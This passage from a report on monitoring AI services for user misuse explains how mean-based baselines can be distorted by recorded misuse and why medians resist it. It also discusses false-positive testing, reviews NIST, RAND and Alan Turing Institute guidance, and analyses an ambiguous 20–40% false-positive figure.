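A per-user baseline is the most vulnerable, because a single day of misuse during recording can ruin it. The invented account averages 40 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 4, and sets off an alarm above 56. If the provider had recorded one more day for the profile, on which a thief sent 240 requests, the mean would have risen to 58 and the standard deviation to almost 58, and the alarm would have gone off only above about 289.

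A profile based on the median, the middle value, is much harder to distort. The account's median is 40 and the typical distance from it is 2, with or without the thief's day. This protection works only if most days in the record are free of misuse.

Unnoticed misuse also complicates the test for false positives. If 1 in 100,000 accounts were misusing the service, a sample of 333,000 presumed ordinary accounts would include about three of them, and a good detector would flag them. The provider might wrongly count these as false alarms and reject the detector. Or it might assume the detector was right and remove every flagged account from the sample, which would guarantee a result of no false positives. To avoid both mistakes, reviewers would have to investigate each flagged account using evidence that the detector hadn't used.

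### Advice from NIST, RAND and the Alan Turing Institute

There is very little official guidance on baselines of normal user behaviour. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. This report, AI 800-4 from the US standards agency NIST, draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. It lists "establishing performance baselines and thresholds" among the field's gaps. Participants wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, but they meant changes in the AI system's performance, such as worsening answers, not in its users' behaviour.

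Participants also said that many organisations weren't looking for violations of their terms of service, and that it was unclear what to do once a monitor had found an anomaly. Rao and colleagues also found that usage monitoring gives a limited understanding of what users intend, that developers know too little about who their users are, and that monitoring may infringe privacy. Reliable labels, which the test on 333,000 accounts would need, are often late, costly or unavailable. The report was meant to collect problems, so it recommends no method and gives no error rates.

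*Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains*, part of a security guide from the American research organisation RAND, offers more practical advice but even less about normal use. It recommends tracking what agents do so that an organisation can detect patterns of misuse and near misses. It lists more than a dozen commercial products for this and mentions drift in the model, but not drift in how people use it. An organisation could follow the advice and keep excellent logs without knowing which entries might indicate misuse.

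*API Usage Pattern Monitoring*, from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, deals with the subject most directly. It describes a technique that tracks request patterns, kinds of input and speed of use to find anomalies. It warns that baselines "may not capture legitimate diversity in usage" and that skilled attackers can blend in with normal traffic. The cases support both warnings.

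It also puts false-positive rates in anomaly detection at "often 20-40%". The Institute cites no source for the figure. It lists two resources, a paper on improving the performance of API gateways and the documentation for a monitoring tool called MLflow, but doesn't connect the figure to either.

The 20–40% figure is also ambiguous. If it means that detectors flag 20–40% of legitimate accounts, a service with 1.2 billion weekly users would flag at least 240 million innocent people every week. Even the six Unix detectors flagged only 1.4% to 6.7% of genuine blocks. If it means that 20–40% of alarms are false, then at least 60% of alarms are correct. That would be an extraordinarily good result for misuse as rare as 1 account in 100,000, and it would give analysts little cause for alert fatigue.
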